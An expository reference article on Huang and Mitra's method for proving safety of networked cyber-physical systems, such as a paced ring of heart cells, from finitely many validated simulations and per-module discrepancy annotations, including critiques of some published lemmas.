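# Sayan Mitra and Zhenqi Huang on proving the safety of networked systems from simulations and modular annotations

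## How simulations can prove safety, and why networks are hard

Huang and Mitra (2014), in *Proofs from simulations and modular annotations*, showed how to prove a safety property of a large network of interacting components from a finite number of simulations. Their method uses one bound for each component, which limits how far apart two of that component's behaviours can drift, and combines these bounds into a guarantee for the whole network. It builds on a 2013 method for single systems, which contains most of the ideas used in the network proof.

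These systems combine computation with physics, as in power grids, implanted medical devices, and aircraft that keep their distance from one another. Engineers usually check such designs by simulating them. Verification is a more ambitious attempt to prove that no behaviour the model allows is dangerous.

### A pacemaker and a ring of heart cells

A recurring example is a pacemaker that stimulates a ring of heart cells. Huang (2016), in *Compositional Analysis of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes each cell by two variables, the voltage x across its membrane and a slower internal variable v:

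ẋ = −x³ + 1.1x² − 0.12x − v + 0.01u₁ + 0.01u₂ + u₃

v̇ = 0.005x − 0.01v

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The inputs u₁ and u₂ are the voltages of the two neighbouring cells. The input u₃ is the pacemaker's pulse, which reaches one cell of the ring and is zero for the rest. At the start, x is between 1.4 and 1.6 and v is between 0 and 0.2. Each cell is a *module*, a component that has its own state variables and takes inputs from other modules.

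Apart from the pacemaker's clock, the state of a three-cell ring is a list of six numbers. A *trajectory* is the path the state follows over time from one initial state x₀, and ξ(x₀, t) is the state at time t on that path. The *reach set* contains every state the system can visit from a given set of initial states within a time bound T. An *invariant* is a property that holds in every reachable state. In *Invariant Verification of Nonlinear Hybrid Automata Networks of Cardiac Cells*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2014) were interested in invariants that cap the heart cells' voltage at some threshold. The unsafe set is then every state in which a cell's voltage exceeds the threshold, and proving the invariant up to time T means showing that the reach set and the unsafe set do not overlap.

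The pacemaker needs a different sort of description because it jumps between two *modes*, pulse on and pulse off. A clock runs in both modes. When the clock reaches the length of a pulse, the pacemaker switches off, and when the pause is over, it switches on again. A model of this kind is a *hybrid automaton*. Within a mode, its state evolves by differential equations. It can jump to another mode whenever its state lies in the *guard*, the set of states in which that jump is possible. A jump may also reset some variables.

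### Why sampling and exact computation both fall short

Simulating the ring takes little computation. It involves picking an initial state, integrating the equations numerically and checking the highest voltage. But there are uncountably many voltages between 1.4 and 1.6, and a thousand runs that stay below the threshold do not rule out a violation from the states in between. An ordinary simulation also records the state only at sampled instants, and with some numerical error. Huang remarks that finitely many simulations alone cannot prove an invariant.

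Computing the reach set exactly, the obvious alternative, is impossible in general for most kinds of hybrid automaton, because reachability is undecidable: no program can take any automaton of the kind, always halt, and always answer correctly whether it reaches a given set. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, showed that reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata, in which each variable changes independently of the others, at a rate between fixed limits, and receives a fresh value whenever those limits change. Without the fresh values, the problem becomes undecidable. The proof, which Mitra sets out for students in *Reachability analysis*, shows that any reachability algorithm for rectangular automata without this requirement could be used to solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, which no algorithm can solve.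 According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), five clocks and a single variable with two possible rates of change are enough to make reachability undecidable.

*On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that a time bound makes reachability decidable for rectangular automata whose variables never decrease. The problem remains undecidable, even with the bound, if both positive and negative rates are allowed. The heart-cell model is well outside the classes covered by these positive results because it has a cubic term and its cells influence one another.

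Although no single procedure can settle every case, a proof for one particular ring may still be possible. *Simulations to Proofs through Discrepancy* (Mitra, 2016) describes how the field responded. After the work on exact reach sets in the early 1990s, researchers began to approximate the reach set over bounded time with polytopes, ellipsoids and other convenient shapes, and later turned to algorithms driven by simulation. An approximation that contains the whole reach set is enough to prove safety if it doesn't overlap the unsafe set, because then the reach set doesn't either.

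### Discrepancy functions

Trajectories that start close together stay close for a while. What a bare simulation lacks is a number for how close. Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, ask the user to supply it, much as programmers supply loop invariants to help a tool verify software. Extra mathematical information of this sort is an *annotation*, and theirs is a *discrepancy function*: a smooth function V of two states that satisfies

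α₁(|x₁ − x₂|) ≤ V(x₁, x₂) ≤ α₂(|x₁ − x₂|)

V(ξ(x₁, t), ξ(x₂, t)) ≤ β(x₁, x₂, t) for all t > 0

The functions α₁ and α₂ are zero at zero and grow without limit, so the first line makes V a stand-in for distance. The second line bounds the separation of two trajectories at time t by a quantity β that depends on their starting points. As those points approach each other, β must shrink to zero. In the simplest case V is the ordinary distance, and the second line becomes |ξ(x₁, t) − ξ(x₂, t)| ≤ β(x₁, x₂, t).

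This method doesn't require trajectories to converge. Control theory's older certificates, contraction metrics and incremental Lyapunov functions, prove that trajectories draw together, and they count as discrepancy functions. A valid bound on how fast trajectories separate also counts. Duggirala and colleagues give an example in which one coordinate, y, follows y₀(1 + t/100), so the gap in y between two trajectories doubles by time 100. A bound that captures this growth is acceptable because, over a bounded time, a smaller initial gap can always compensate for the spreading.

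A general-purpose choice is also available when the right-hand side f of the differential equation has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L|x₁ − x₂| for all pairs of states. The distance between two trajectories at time t is then at most e^(Lt) times their initial distance. This bound is easy to obtain but often very loose.

### The 2013 method, step by step

Given a discrepancy function, the algorithm runs as follows.

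1. Build a *cover* of the initial set: finitely many balls of radius δ that together contain every initial state.
2. From the centre x₀ of each ball, run a *validated simulation*. The solver returns a sequence of boxes, each certain to contain the true trajectory throughout one time step, which takes care of both the sampling gaps and the numerical error.
3. Find ε, the largest value that β(x, x₀, t) takes for any x in the ball and any t up to T. Widen every box to include all states whose V-distance from it is at most ε. The result is a *tube* that contains every trajectory starting in the ball.
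4. Compare the tube with the unsafe set. If they do not overlap, accept the ball and set it aside. If one of the widened boxes lies entirely inside the unsafe set, stop and report "unsafe".
5. If the tube merely clips the unsafe set, keep the ball. Halve δ and the time step, cover what remains, and repeat. When no ball is left, report "safe".

An electrical circuit shows how the choice of annotation affects the number of simulations needed. Its current starts between 3 and 5 and must not exceed 3 between times 1 and 1.2. The circuit is damped, so even a current of 5 drops to about 2.5 by time 1. But its Lipschitz constant is about 2.92, so the general-purpose bound allows an initial gap of 0.1 to grow to almost 1.9 in one unit of time. A tube that wide crosses the limit, and the algorithm has to refine. Duggirala and colleagues needed 70 simulations with this bound, compared with 10 using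 either a contraction metric or an incremental Lyapunov function, both of which capture the damping.

The same routine also handles systems that change mode on a schedule, where the user knows each switching time only to within an interval. The algorithm takes the modes in order and passes the states reached during one switching interval to the next mode as its initial set. This set is an over-approximation, so it may include states that the system never visits, and a box inside the unsafe set may come from one of those states. When the routine cannot rule this out, it returns a third answer, that the initial approximation is too large, and the algorithm starts over with narrower switching intervals and smaller balls.

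### Soundness and relative completeness

An algorithm is *sound* if its answers "safe" and "unsafe" are always correct. The 2013 method's "safe" answers are correct because the balls together contain every initial state, and every trajectory from a ball stays inside that ball's tube. If no tube overlaps the unsafe set, no trajectory can enter it. An "unsafe" answer is correct because the method has found a widened box that lies entirely inside the unsafe set, and that box contains a piece of a real trajectory.

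A sound algorithm may still never finish. *Relative completeness* means that it does finish whenever small changes would not alter its answer. Suppose the system is safe with some margin, so that even the states within a small distance ε₀ of its trajectories are safe. As δ and the time step shrink, the tubes become thin enough to fit inside this margin, and the algorithm accepts them all. If some trajectory enters the unsafe set, then, because that set is open, it also contains a small neighborhood of the state reached, and eventually a widened box fits inside that neighborhood. For hybrid automata, Huang and colleagues apply the margin to the model itself, requiring the answer to stay the same under all sufficiently small changes to the initial set and the differential equations.

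If the highest voltage in a ring exactly equals the threshold, the ring is safe, but every tube around the peak crosses the threshold, and the algorithm may keep refining forever. Because the safety problem is undecidable, the method doesn't guarantee an answer for systems that are safe with no margin, which few engineers would want to build. In practice, the margin must also exceed the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

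A method that is sure to terminate can still be slow. In six dimensions, covering the same region with balls of half the radius takes roughly 64 times as many balls. The early running times were still good. In their conference slides for *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, the three researchers reported that their tool, C2E2, verified a pair of coupled Van der Pol oscillators (four variables) in 1.4 seconds, while the rival tools Flow* and Ariadne took 91 and 271 seconds. On a model of moving vehicles, the number of simulations grew exponentially, doubling with every four variables added, from 32 at twelve variables to 256 at twenty-four, but the largest case took only 54 seconds.

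### One bound for the whole network

All of these results assume that a discrepancy function is given. For a linear system, a computer can find one by solving a matrix equation. For nonlinear systems, there is no general method. The usual approach is to guess a template, such as a polynomial in the differences between the two states, and have an optimisation program search for coefficients that satisfy the definition. If the search fails, the user has to try another approach.

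Templates scale badly because, as Huang warns, the number of unknown coefficients can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Fixing the degree at four makes the growth polynomial, but the number still becomes large. A polynomial in six differences, enough for three of the heart cells above, has up to 210 coefficients. Sixteen cells have 32 variables and need up to 58,905 coefficients.

Another approach computes a local bound as the simulation proceeds, without a template. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the differential equations, whose eigenvalues limit how fast nearby trajectories can separate. For one heart cell, this is a two-by-two matrix in which only one entry, −3x² + 2.2x − 0.12, varies with the state, and a bound takes a few lines of algebra. For sixteen cells, the matrix is 32 by 32 with sixteen varying entries, and the bound must hold for every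 combination of voltages the tube might contain. Huang notes that in practice the eigenvalues become harder to compute as the dimension rises. Neither approach could handle delayed signals, which are common between real components.

Designers routinely connect the same components in different ways, for instance to compare a ring with a line or to add a link between two distant cells. Each cell keeps its own equations, but the coupling terms change, so a discrepancy function for the old network may not be valid for the new one, and the search has to start again. Huang and Mitra avoided repeating the search by annotating the individual modules, which rewiring does not change, and deriving the network's bound from those annotations.

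## Combining the modules' bounds into a proof for the network

A module in a network can behave differently on two runs because it starts from a different state or receives different inputs. The discrepancy functions of the 2013 method describe systems without inputs, so they cover only the effect of the starting state. Huang and Mitra added a term for the inputs. They then had to deal with a circularity, because each module's inputs are the states of other modules and no module's bound can be worked out before its neighbours' bounds.

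### Input-to-state discrepancy

Take one module, two initial states θ and θ′, and two input signals u and u′. Let ξ and ξ′ be the resulting trajectories. An *input-to-state (IS) discrepancy function* is a continuous function V of two states that satisfies

α(|x − x′|) ≤ V(x, x′) ≤ ᾱ(|x − x′|)

V(ξ(t), ξ′(t)) ≤ β(|θ − θ′|, t) + ∫₀ᵗ γ(|u(s) − u′(s)|) ds

The functions α, ᾱ and γ are zero at zero and strictly increasing, as is β in its first argument. V again stands in for the distance between two states. Because α gives a lower bound on V, the two states are at most α⁻¹(m) apart if V is at most m.

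In the second line, β limits the effect of different starting states, and the integral adds up the effect of every difference between the inputs from time zero onwards. A heart cell's inputs include its neighbours' voltages, so its integral keeps growing while those voltages differ between the two runs. The talk slides *Verification from Simulations and Modular Annotations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) use a simpler version in which V is the ordinary distance and α drops out.

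Incremental integral input-to-state stability, an older property from control theory, uses the same inequality but also requires β to fall to zero over time, so that two trajectories with identical inputs converge. In *Further Results on Incremental Input-to-State Stability*, Angeli (2009) proved a converse Lyapunov theorem for this property, which means that every system with the property has an energy-like function that certifies it. Anyone who has proved this kind of stability for a module already has an IS discrepancy function for it.

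Like the 2013 method, IS discrepancy has no such requirement, so a Lipschitz constant is again enough to give a module a valid but loose bound over bounded time.

### The reduced model

Suppose that two modules form a loop, so that the state of each is the input of the other. Subscripts now number the modules. Consider two runs of the network in which module 1's initial states are at most δ₁ apart and module 2's are at most δ₂ apart, and write V₁(t) and V₂(t) for the separations at time t. The definition gives

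V₁(t) ≤ β₁(δ₁, t) + ∫₀ᵗ γ₁(α₂⁻¹(V₂(s))) ds

and the same inequality with the indices swapped. Each has the other's unknown on its right-hand side. Huang and Mitra put new variables m₁ and m₂ in place of the unknowns, turned the inequalities into equations, and differentiated:

ṁ₁ = ∂β₁(δ₁, t)/∂t + γ₁(α₂⁻¹(m₂))

ṁ₂ = ∂β₂(δ₂, t)/∂t + γ₂(α₁⁻¹(m₁))

with m₁(0) = β₁(δ₁, 0) and m₂(0) = β₂(δ₂, 0). This is the *reduced model*. It has no inputs and only one initial state, so it has a single trajectory, which a solver can compute.

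For N modules there are N equations:

ṁᵢ = ∂βᵢ(δᵢ, t)/∂t + Σⱼ γᵢⱼ(αⱼ⁻¹(mⱼ))

The sum runs over the modules j that send signals to module i. Each sender has its own γᵢⱼ, because a module may respond strongly to one neighbour and weakly to another. A ring of sixteen heart cells has 32 state variables, but its reduced model has only sixteen distance variables. If the pacemaker's pulse is a fixed function of time, it is the same in both runs and adds nothing to the sum, so all sixteen cells can share one annotation.

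Fan and Mitra (2015) point out in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* that rewiring the modules changes only the reduced model. Linking two distant cells adds one γ term to each of their equations.

The construction also works for delayed signals, which Huang, Fan and Mitra (2017) treat in *Bounded invariant verification for time-delayed nonlinear networked dynamical systems*. Each connection has a constant delay, and the reduced model has the same delays, so mⱼ(t) in the equation for module i becomes mⱼ(t − d), where d is the delay from j to i. Before time zero, every signal equals its initial value. The proof needs little change, but the solver must give guaranteed error bounds for delayed equations. Delays can change a signal's shape as well as its timing. When Huang simulated a paced ring of three cells and raised one delay from 100 to 150, a cell's voltage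 curve changed shape because its neighbours' signals arrived in a different combination.

### Why the reduced model bounds the network

Let ξ be the network's trajectory from an initial state θ, and let m be the trajectory of the reduced model. The central theorem is that every trajectory ξ′ whose initial state lies within δᵢ of θ in each module i satisfies

Vᵢ(ξᵢ(t), ξ′ᵢ(t)) ≤ mᵢ(t) for every module i and every time t.

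Widening one simulation by m(t) therefore gives a tube that contains every neighbouring trajectory. The tube can be wide in one module's variables and narrow in another's.

The theorem does not require the network to be stable or to satisfy a small-gain condition, the usual requirement in control theory that a disturbance come back weaker after travelling around a loop. If a loop amplifies differences, m grows, which widens the tube.

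A direct proof is again circular, because showing that m₁ stays above V₁ requires m₂ to stay above V₂, and vice versa. At time zero, m₁ may equal V₁ and m₂ may equal V₂, which leaves no slack to start from. Huang's proof therefore adds some slack and removes it at the end.

1. Pick a small ε > 0. Add ε to both initial values of the reduced model and to both right-hand sides, and call the enlarged solutions m₁ᵉ and m₂ᵉ.
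2. Define the margin g₁(t) = m₁ᵉ(t) − β₁(δ₁, t) − ∫₀ᵗ γ₁(|ξ₂(s) − ξ′₂(s)|) ds, and define g₂ in the same way. As long as g₁ is positive, m₁ᵉ is above V₁. Both margins equal ε at time zero.
3. Suppose that a margin eventually reaches zero, and let t* be the first time this happens. Say it is g₁. Since g₁ fell from ε to zero, its derivative was negative at some earlier time s.
4. At time s that derivative equals ε + γ₁(α₂⁻¹(m₂ᵉ)) − γ₁(|ξ₂ − ξ′₂|). But g₂ was still positive then, so m₂ᵉ was above V₂, and α₂⁻¹(m₂ᵉ) was larger than the distance |ξ₂ − ξ′₂|. The derivative was therefore at least ε, which contradicts step 3.
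5. So neither margin ever reaches zero, and the enlarged solutions stay above the true separations. Now let ε go to zero. The right-hand sides are Lipschitz, so at any fixed time the enlarged solutions converge to m₁ and m₂, and the bound survives in the limit.

The argument in steps 3 and 4 works because the two bounds protect each other. Neither can fail first.

### How precise the tubes are

A tube that contains every neighbouring trajectory is useful only if it can also be made narrow. Fix T, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for the functions γ₁ ∘ α₂⁻¹ and γ₂ ∘ α₁⁻¹. Integrating the reduced model (without delays) and adding the two equations gives

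m₁(t) + m₂(t) ≤ (C₁ + C₂) e^(Lt)

where Cᵢ is the largest value of βᵢ(δᵢ, t) up to time T. As δ₁ and δ₂ shrink, C₁ and C₂ go to zero while e^(LT) stays the same, so the tube becomes as narrow as one likes.

The Lipschitz assumption matters, and it excludes some natural choices of V. If V is the squared distance, then α⁻¹ is a square root, which is infinitely steep at zero. With βᵢ = δ² and γᵢ(u) = u in both modules, the reduced model becomes ṁ = √m, and its solution is (δ + t/2)². As δ goes to zero, this approaches t²/4, so the tube keeps a positive width for every t > 0, however fine the cover. Using the distance itself as V avoids this problem.

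The precision theorem also requires T to be fixed before δ is chosen. Huang's thesis states it with δ chosen first, but the proof fixes T, and Huang and colleagues state the result with T first. The thesis's statement is too strong, because in the two-module example below, m eventually grows without limit for every positive δ, although the real trajectories converge.

The verification algorithm is the 2013 algorithm with a different way of widening the boxes. For each ball in the cover, it runs a validated simulation of the whole network and another of the reduced model. It takes the largest value of m within each time step and uses it to widen the network's box for that step. It also has a different test for answering "unsafe", which requires one of the boxes to lie entirely inside the unsafe set before widening.

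The arguments for soundness and relative completeness carry over from the 2013 method. Soundness follows from the central theorem, which guarantees that each tube contains every trajectory starting in its ball. Relative completeness follows from the precision result, which shows that the tubes can be made narrow enough to fit inside any safety margin.

For unsafe systems, the argument relies on the simulations themselves, because one of their original boxes has to fit inside the unsafe set. If some trajectory enters the unsafe set, the centres of the balls get arbitrarily close to its initial state as the balls shrink, and a simulation from one of these centres eventually has a whole box inside the set.

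The number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, but for a network of sixteen heart cells, halving every radius could multiply the number of balls by 2³², about four billion. The reduced model makes the bound easier to find, but the balls still have to cover the network's whole initial set, which has 32 dimensions in this case. The method is practical for such networks only when a coarse cover is enough, which depends on how tight m is.

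### A worked example with two modules

The following example, made for this reference and not taken from the papers, shows how loose m can become:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 0.5x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂ + 0.5x₁

Each module on its own is stable. With V as the ordinary distance, β(δ, t) = δe^(−t) and γ(u) = 0.5u form a valid annotation for both. If both modules start with the same offset δ, then m₁ and m₂ are equal, and the reduced model is a single equation, ṁ = −δe^(−t) + 0.5m, with m(0) = δ. Its solution is

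m(t) = δ(e^(t/2) + 2e^(−t))/3

The true distance in each module is δe^(−t/2). The bound m starts to fall at the same rate and stays close to the true distance at first. But m reaches its minimum of about 0.79δ just before time 1, returns to δ soon after time 2, and keeps growing. At time 10, m is about 49δ, whereas the true distance is about 0.007δ.

The integral causes this. In the exact solution for module 1, the effect at time t of an input difference at time s is weighted by e^(−(t−s)), so it fades. But γ depends only on the size of the difference, not when it occurred, so the integral keeps every old difference at full weight. Each module's bound is then used to compute the other's. Requiring convergence, as incremental integral input-to-state stability does, would not help, since β already goes to zero here.

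Restarting the bound removes most of the excess. Every 0.1 time units, the current value of m becomes the new initial distance and the integral restarts from zero. Each interval multiplies the bound by about 0.954, so after a hundred intervals the bound is about 0.009δ, close to the true value. Restarting is valid because the annotation holds for any pair of states, including those the network reaches later.

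Restarts can greatly reduce the amount of computation. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ each start anywhere in an interval of length 1, and that a proof requires the tube at time 10 to extend no more than 0.1 to either side of the simulation. With the original bound, δ must be about 0.002 and the cover needs roughly 61,000 squares, compared with one square with restarts.

Fan and Mitra's local IS discrepancy is the published counterpart of restarting. They divide the simulation into short time intervals, compute new coefficients for each from the states near the simulation, and use the distance accumulated by the end of one interval as the initial distance for the next. Restarting loosens the bound when β(δ, 0) is larger than δ, as can happen after a change of coordinates, because every restart then multiplies the bound by the same factor greater than one. For this reason, Fan and Mitra suggest keeping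 one set of coordinates over several intervals.

Without restarts, how useful the bound is depends largely on how strong the coupling is. With a general strength g in place of the example's 0.5, the reduced model's solution is δ(g·e^(gt) + e^(−t))/(1 + g). For g = 0.05, the bound at time 10 is about 0.08δ instead of 49δ. This fits Huang's remark that the method performs best on networks of stable modules with light coupling. The heart cells are lightly coupled, since a neighbour's voltage enters with a coefficient of only 0.01. But they are stable only part of the time, because a small gap in a cell's voltage tends to grow while that voltage is between about 0.06 and 0.67, where the varying entry of the Jacobian is positive.

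Restarting cannot tighten every loose bound, because the reduced model's input terms are never negative. A coupling can therefore only add to the bound, even when it pulls trajectories together. Huang notes that a single unstable module makes the reduced model unstable even if the network is stable. This is a drawback for control systems, where a controller often has to stabilise something that would otherwise drift.

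The loss of signs can matter even when no module is unstable. In another made-up example, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, the state moves in circles, and an offset of δ in both variables never grows beyond about 1.4δ in either. The annotation β = δ, γ(u) = u gives m(t) = δe^t, which is about 22,000δ at time 10, and restarting doesn't change this. Treating the two variables as one module solves the problem, since rotation preserves distances. But someone then has to find a discrepancy function for a larger module, so the choice of how to divide a network into modules affects whether the proof succeeds.

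## Extending the proof to modules that switch modes

The reduced model assumes that each module's differential equations never change. The more realistic heart cells that Huang and colleagues set out to verify each have 29 modes with different equations, and a cell changes mode when its voltage crosses a threshold. Five such cells have 29⁵ = 20,511,149 possible combinations of modes, and annotating the network as a whole would require a separate discrepancy function for each combination.

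Annotating the modules turns this product into a sum. The user supplies one IS discrepancy function for each mode of each cell, which makes 5 × 29 = 145 functions, or 29 if the cells are identical. The algorithm builds a reduced model for a combination of modes only when a simulation enters that combination, using the five annotations that apply.

### Computing the annotations

If L is a Lipschitz constant, in both state and input, for a module's equations in one mode, then β(δ, t) = δe^(Lt) and γ(s) = Le^(LT)s form a valid annotation for that mode up to time T, with V as the ordinary distance between states. No program can compute L for every function, but Huang points to methods for polynomials and trigonometric functions on a bounded region. A proof of incremental stability gives a much better annotation, but it requires a suitable Lyapunov function, which is often hard to find.

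Huang and colleagues give a sharper recipe for modules whose inputs enter linearly, as in ẋ = f(x) + Bu. It uses the Jacobian J of f, or more exactly its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2. Only this part affects distances, because the rate of change of |y|² depends on yᵀJy, and the rest of J cancels out of that product. If μ is at least as large as every eigenvalue of the symmetric part at every state, then

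d|y|/dt ≤ μ|y| + |B||Δu|

and integrating gives

|y(t)| ≤ e^(μt)|y(0)| + c|B| ∫₀ᵗ |Δu(s)| ds

where c is the largest value of e^(μs) for s between 0 and T. The published version adds ½ to μ, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid. To find μ, the researchers use either MATLAB's optimisation toolbox or a sum-of-squares solver. The solver's answer comes with a certificate, whereas a general-purpose optimiser can stop at a local maximum and return a value that is too small.

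The simpler rule for linear modules, ẋ = Ax + Bu, is wrong as stated. Huang and colleagues take the largest eigenvalue of A itself as the growth rate. Huang similarly states that if A is stable, the distance between two trajectories with the same input is at most e^(−λt) times its initial value, for some λ > 0. The matrix A = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] is a counterexample. Both its eigenvalues are −1, so all trajectories eventually converge. But two trajectories that start 1 apart in the second coordinate are e^(−1)√101 ≈ 3.7 apart at time 1. The eigenvalue rule gives 0.37, and no positive λ works because the distance grows at first.

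A bound that is too small can lead to a false proof. Suppose this system starts within 0.1 of the origin, and a state is unsafe if its first coordinate exceeds 0.2. The simulation from the centre of the ball stays at the origin, and a tube of radius 0.1e^(−t) never reaches the unsafe set, so the algorithm returns "safe". But on the trajectory from (0, 0.1), the first coordinate is te^(−t), which reaches 0.37 at time 1.

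One simple repair is to allow a constant factor, which gives the valid bound 7.4e^(−t/2) for this matrix. The other is to measure distance with the weighted norm √(y₁² + 100y₂²), so that distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t/2) from the start. The weighted distance is between one and ten times the ordinary distance, so the bound on the ordinary distance is 10e^(−t/2). The table compares the bounds for an initial distance of 1 and identical inputs.

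| Method | Bound | At t = 1 | At t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest true distance | | 3.7 | 0.34 |
| Constant factor | 7.4e^(−t/2) | 4.5 | 0.61 |
| Weighted norm | 10e^(−t/2) | 6.1 | 0.82 |
| Symmetric part of A, with the added ½ | e^(4.5t) | 90 | 5.9 × 10⁹ |
| Lipschitz constant | e^(10.1t) | 24,000 | 8.5 × 10²¹ |
| Eigenvalue of A (invalid) | e^(−t) | 0.37 | 0.0067 |

Huang obtains λ by solving a Lyapunov equation, and Huang and colleagues solve linear matrix inequalities. Both procedures normally produce a weighted norm, so the annotations they computed may well have been valid even though the printed statements are not.

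### Local bounds along a simulation

A single μ has to cover the worst state that a module could ever be in. To avoid this, Fan and Mitra compute their local bounds one time step at a time:

1. Take the region between two successive boxes of the validated simulation and widen it using the Lipschitz constant. The result contains every trajectory in the tube during that step. The Lipschitz bound does little damage here because it applies for one short step only.
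2. Find the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian's symmetric part at the centre of this region.
3. Add a bound on how much that eigenvalue can vary within the region. The sum, b, is the growth rate for the step.
4. Add the simulation error to the tube's radius, multiply by e^(bτ), where τ is the length of the step, and move on to the next step.

Where trajectories converge, b can be negative, and the tube narrows.

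The choice of coordinates matters here too. In the system ẋ₁ = 3x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁, the state oscillates and the distance between any two trajectories stays bounded. But the symmetric part of the system's matrix has an eigenvalue of 1, so the bound on how much that distance can grow is a factor of e^t. Fan and Mitra change to coordinates in which the motion is a plain rotation, and the bound becomes the constant √3.

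The two-variable heart cell from the start of this reference also benefits. With the ordinary distance, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is 0.66 at the worst voltage. Multiplying v by √200, about 14, before measuring distances makes the off-diagonal entries cancel. The eigenvalues are then −0.01 and −3x² + 2.2x − 0.12, which peaks at 0.28. A single bound for all voltages must use the rate 0.28, while a local bound uses it only near the peak and falls to −0.01 when the voltage is well outside the range from 0.06 to 0.67.

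### Errors in the input term

Fan and Mitra extend the local bound to modules with inputs. Over one time step, starting at time 0, their formula is

|y(t)| ≤ e^(at)|y(0)| + Me^(at) ∫₀ᵗ |Δu(s)| ds

where a is the eigenvalue bound plus ½, and M limits how strongly the equations respond to the input. Their proof bounds |y|² by an expression containing the integral of |Δu|², and then drops the squares. That step is invalid: if the inputs differ by 1 for 0.01 time units, the square root of the integral of |Δu|² is 0.1, but the integral of |Δu| is only 0.01.

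The formula is still correct when a is zero or positive, because it follows from the inequality for d|y|/dt above. It can fail when a is negative. For ẋ = −x + u, a is −½ and M is 1. If two trajectories start at the same state and their inputs always differ by 1, they are 0.99 apart at time 5, but the formula gives a bound of only 0.41. The factor e^(at) shrinks the whole integral as if every input difference had occurred at time zero. Replacing that factor with 1 when a is negative repairs the bound.

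Sibai and Mitra (2020), in *State Estimation of Open Dynamical Systems with Slow Inputs*, correct an earlier lemma on local IS discrepancy. Their reference list identifies its source as the 2017 paper by Huang, Fan and Mitra on networks with delays. The corrected lemma bounds the squared distance and keeps the squares throughout. In the notation used here, for a time step that ends at time h, it is

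|y(t)|² ≤ e^(2at)|y(0)|² + M²e^(2ah) ∫₀ᵗ |Δu(s)|² ds

It also allows inputs that jump, such as a pacemaker's pulse. The reduced model stays precise here even though the distance is squared, unlike in the earlier example, because γ is also quadratic. If every module uses this form, the square in γ cancels the square root in α⁻¹, so the coupling terms are linear in m.

The corrected lemma still needs a to be zero or positive. It fails for ẋ = −x + u with h = 5, where the squared distance at time 5 is about 0.99 but the right-hand side is only 0.03. The same repair, replacing e^(2ah) with 1, works here.

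These errors do not affect the theorem that combines the annotations, because it assumes the annotations are valid. But if an annotation is invalid, a "safe" answer that relies on it may be wrong.

### Learning the bound from data

All of these recipes need the module's equations. For a car, the "model" may be a mixture of simulation code, block diagrams and lookup tables, and nobody can write down its equations. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DryVR*, treat the simulator as a black box and learn the bound from its output. They assume that, within a mode, the distance between two trajectories at time t is at most Ke^(rt) times their initial distance. Taking logarithms gives

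ln(|y(t)| / |y(0)|) ≤ ln K + rt

Each pair of simulated trajectories gives one point per sampled time on a graph of the left-hand side against t. Finding K and r means finding a straight line with no points above it, which is a linear program. Among these lines, the method chooses one as low as possible at the final time, to keep the tube narrow. If a single line would be too steep, it divides the time horizon into intervals and learns a rate for each.

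Fan and colleagues state that if the line is fitted to k ≥ (1/p) ln(1/q) independently drawn points, then with probability at least 1 − q it fails for less than a fraction p of all points. With p = q = 0.01, this takes 461 points. However, their proof covers only a line fixed in advance, and the method fits its line to the sample. Standard learning theory covers fitted lines too, but generally requires a larger sample. Points from the same trajectory are also not independent, so ten trajectories with a thousand time points each provide much weaker evidence than ten thousand independent draws.

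The researchers tested the learned bounds on 1,000 new trajectories per mode, for dozens of modes. Bounds learned from more than ten trajectories held at 96% of the test points, and those learned from more than twenty held at over 99.9%. But the points where a bound failed could be close to the unsafe set, and DryVR's "safe" answers are guaranteed only if the learned bound is correct everywhere that matters. The learned bound also has no input term, so it can't be used as a module's annotation in the reduced model.

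DryVR requires an explicit description of the switching, given as a graph whose edges specify the time interval for each switch. This allows some proofs to be reused. If one graph permits every switching sequence that another does, a safety proof for the first also covers the second. A polynomial-time test can often show that one graph permits all of another's sequences. Under a further condition, safety for one pass through a graph implies safety for any number of repetitions.

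### When only part of a tube switches

Switching modes makes the proof harder even when every mode has a valid annotation. A discrepancy function compares trajectories in the same mode, but trajectories that start in the same ball may cross a threshold at different times, and some may not cross it at all.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm starts with a validated simulation from the ball's centre and divides it into fragments, one for each combination of modes it passes through. For each fragment, the algorithm solves that fragment's reduced model and widens the boxes. At the end of the fragment, it applies the switch, including any reset, to the last widened box and uses the radius of the result as the initial distance for the next fragment. The resulting tube contains every trajectory from the ball that makes the same switches as the simulation within the same time steps. The remaining trajectories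 require separate simulations.

Suppose a cell changes mode when its voltage reaches 0.3. If the simulated voltage peaks at 0.29 but the tube extends to 0.31, the tube contains states where the cell can switch, although the simulation doesn't reach them. The algorithm takes the part of the tube that lies in the guard, applies the reset, covers the result with new balls, and starts a simulation in the new mode from the centre of each ball.

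The opposite happens if the simulated voltage peaks at 0.31 but the tube also contains trajectories that peak at 0.29. The simulation switches modes while part of the tube stays in the old one. The algorithm covers that part with new balls and simulates from their centres in the old mode.

When the simulation misses a switch, the clock for the new simulations starts at the earliest time any state in the tube could have switched, so they run long enough to cover the trajectories that switch first. New simulations can branch again, so the algorithm limits the number of branches. If the algorithm exceeds that limit, or if a tube partly overlaps the unsafe set, it refines the cover as before, doubles the limit, and tries again.

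The algorithm accepts a ball as safe only if the tubes from all branches avoid the unsafe set. Only the ball's first simulation can justify an "unsafe" answer, because the later ones start from states the network may never reach.

### Assumptions and guarantees

The "safe" answers are sound because every trajectory can be cut into segments, each of which lies in the tube of some simulation. This argument requires switches to be deterministic and urgent, meaning that only one jump is possible from any state and a module must jump as soon as it reaches a guard. It therefore doesn't cover a controller that may react at any moment within a time window, although the 2013 method could handle such windows for switches on a schedule.

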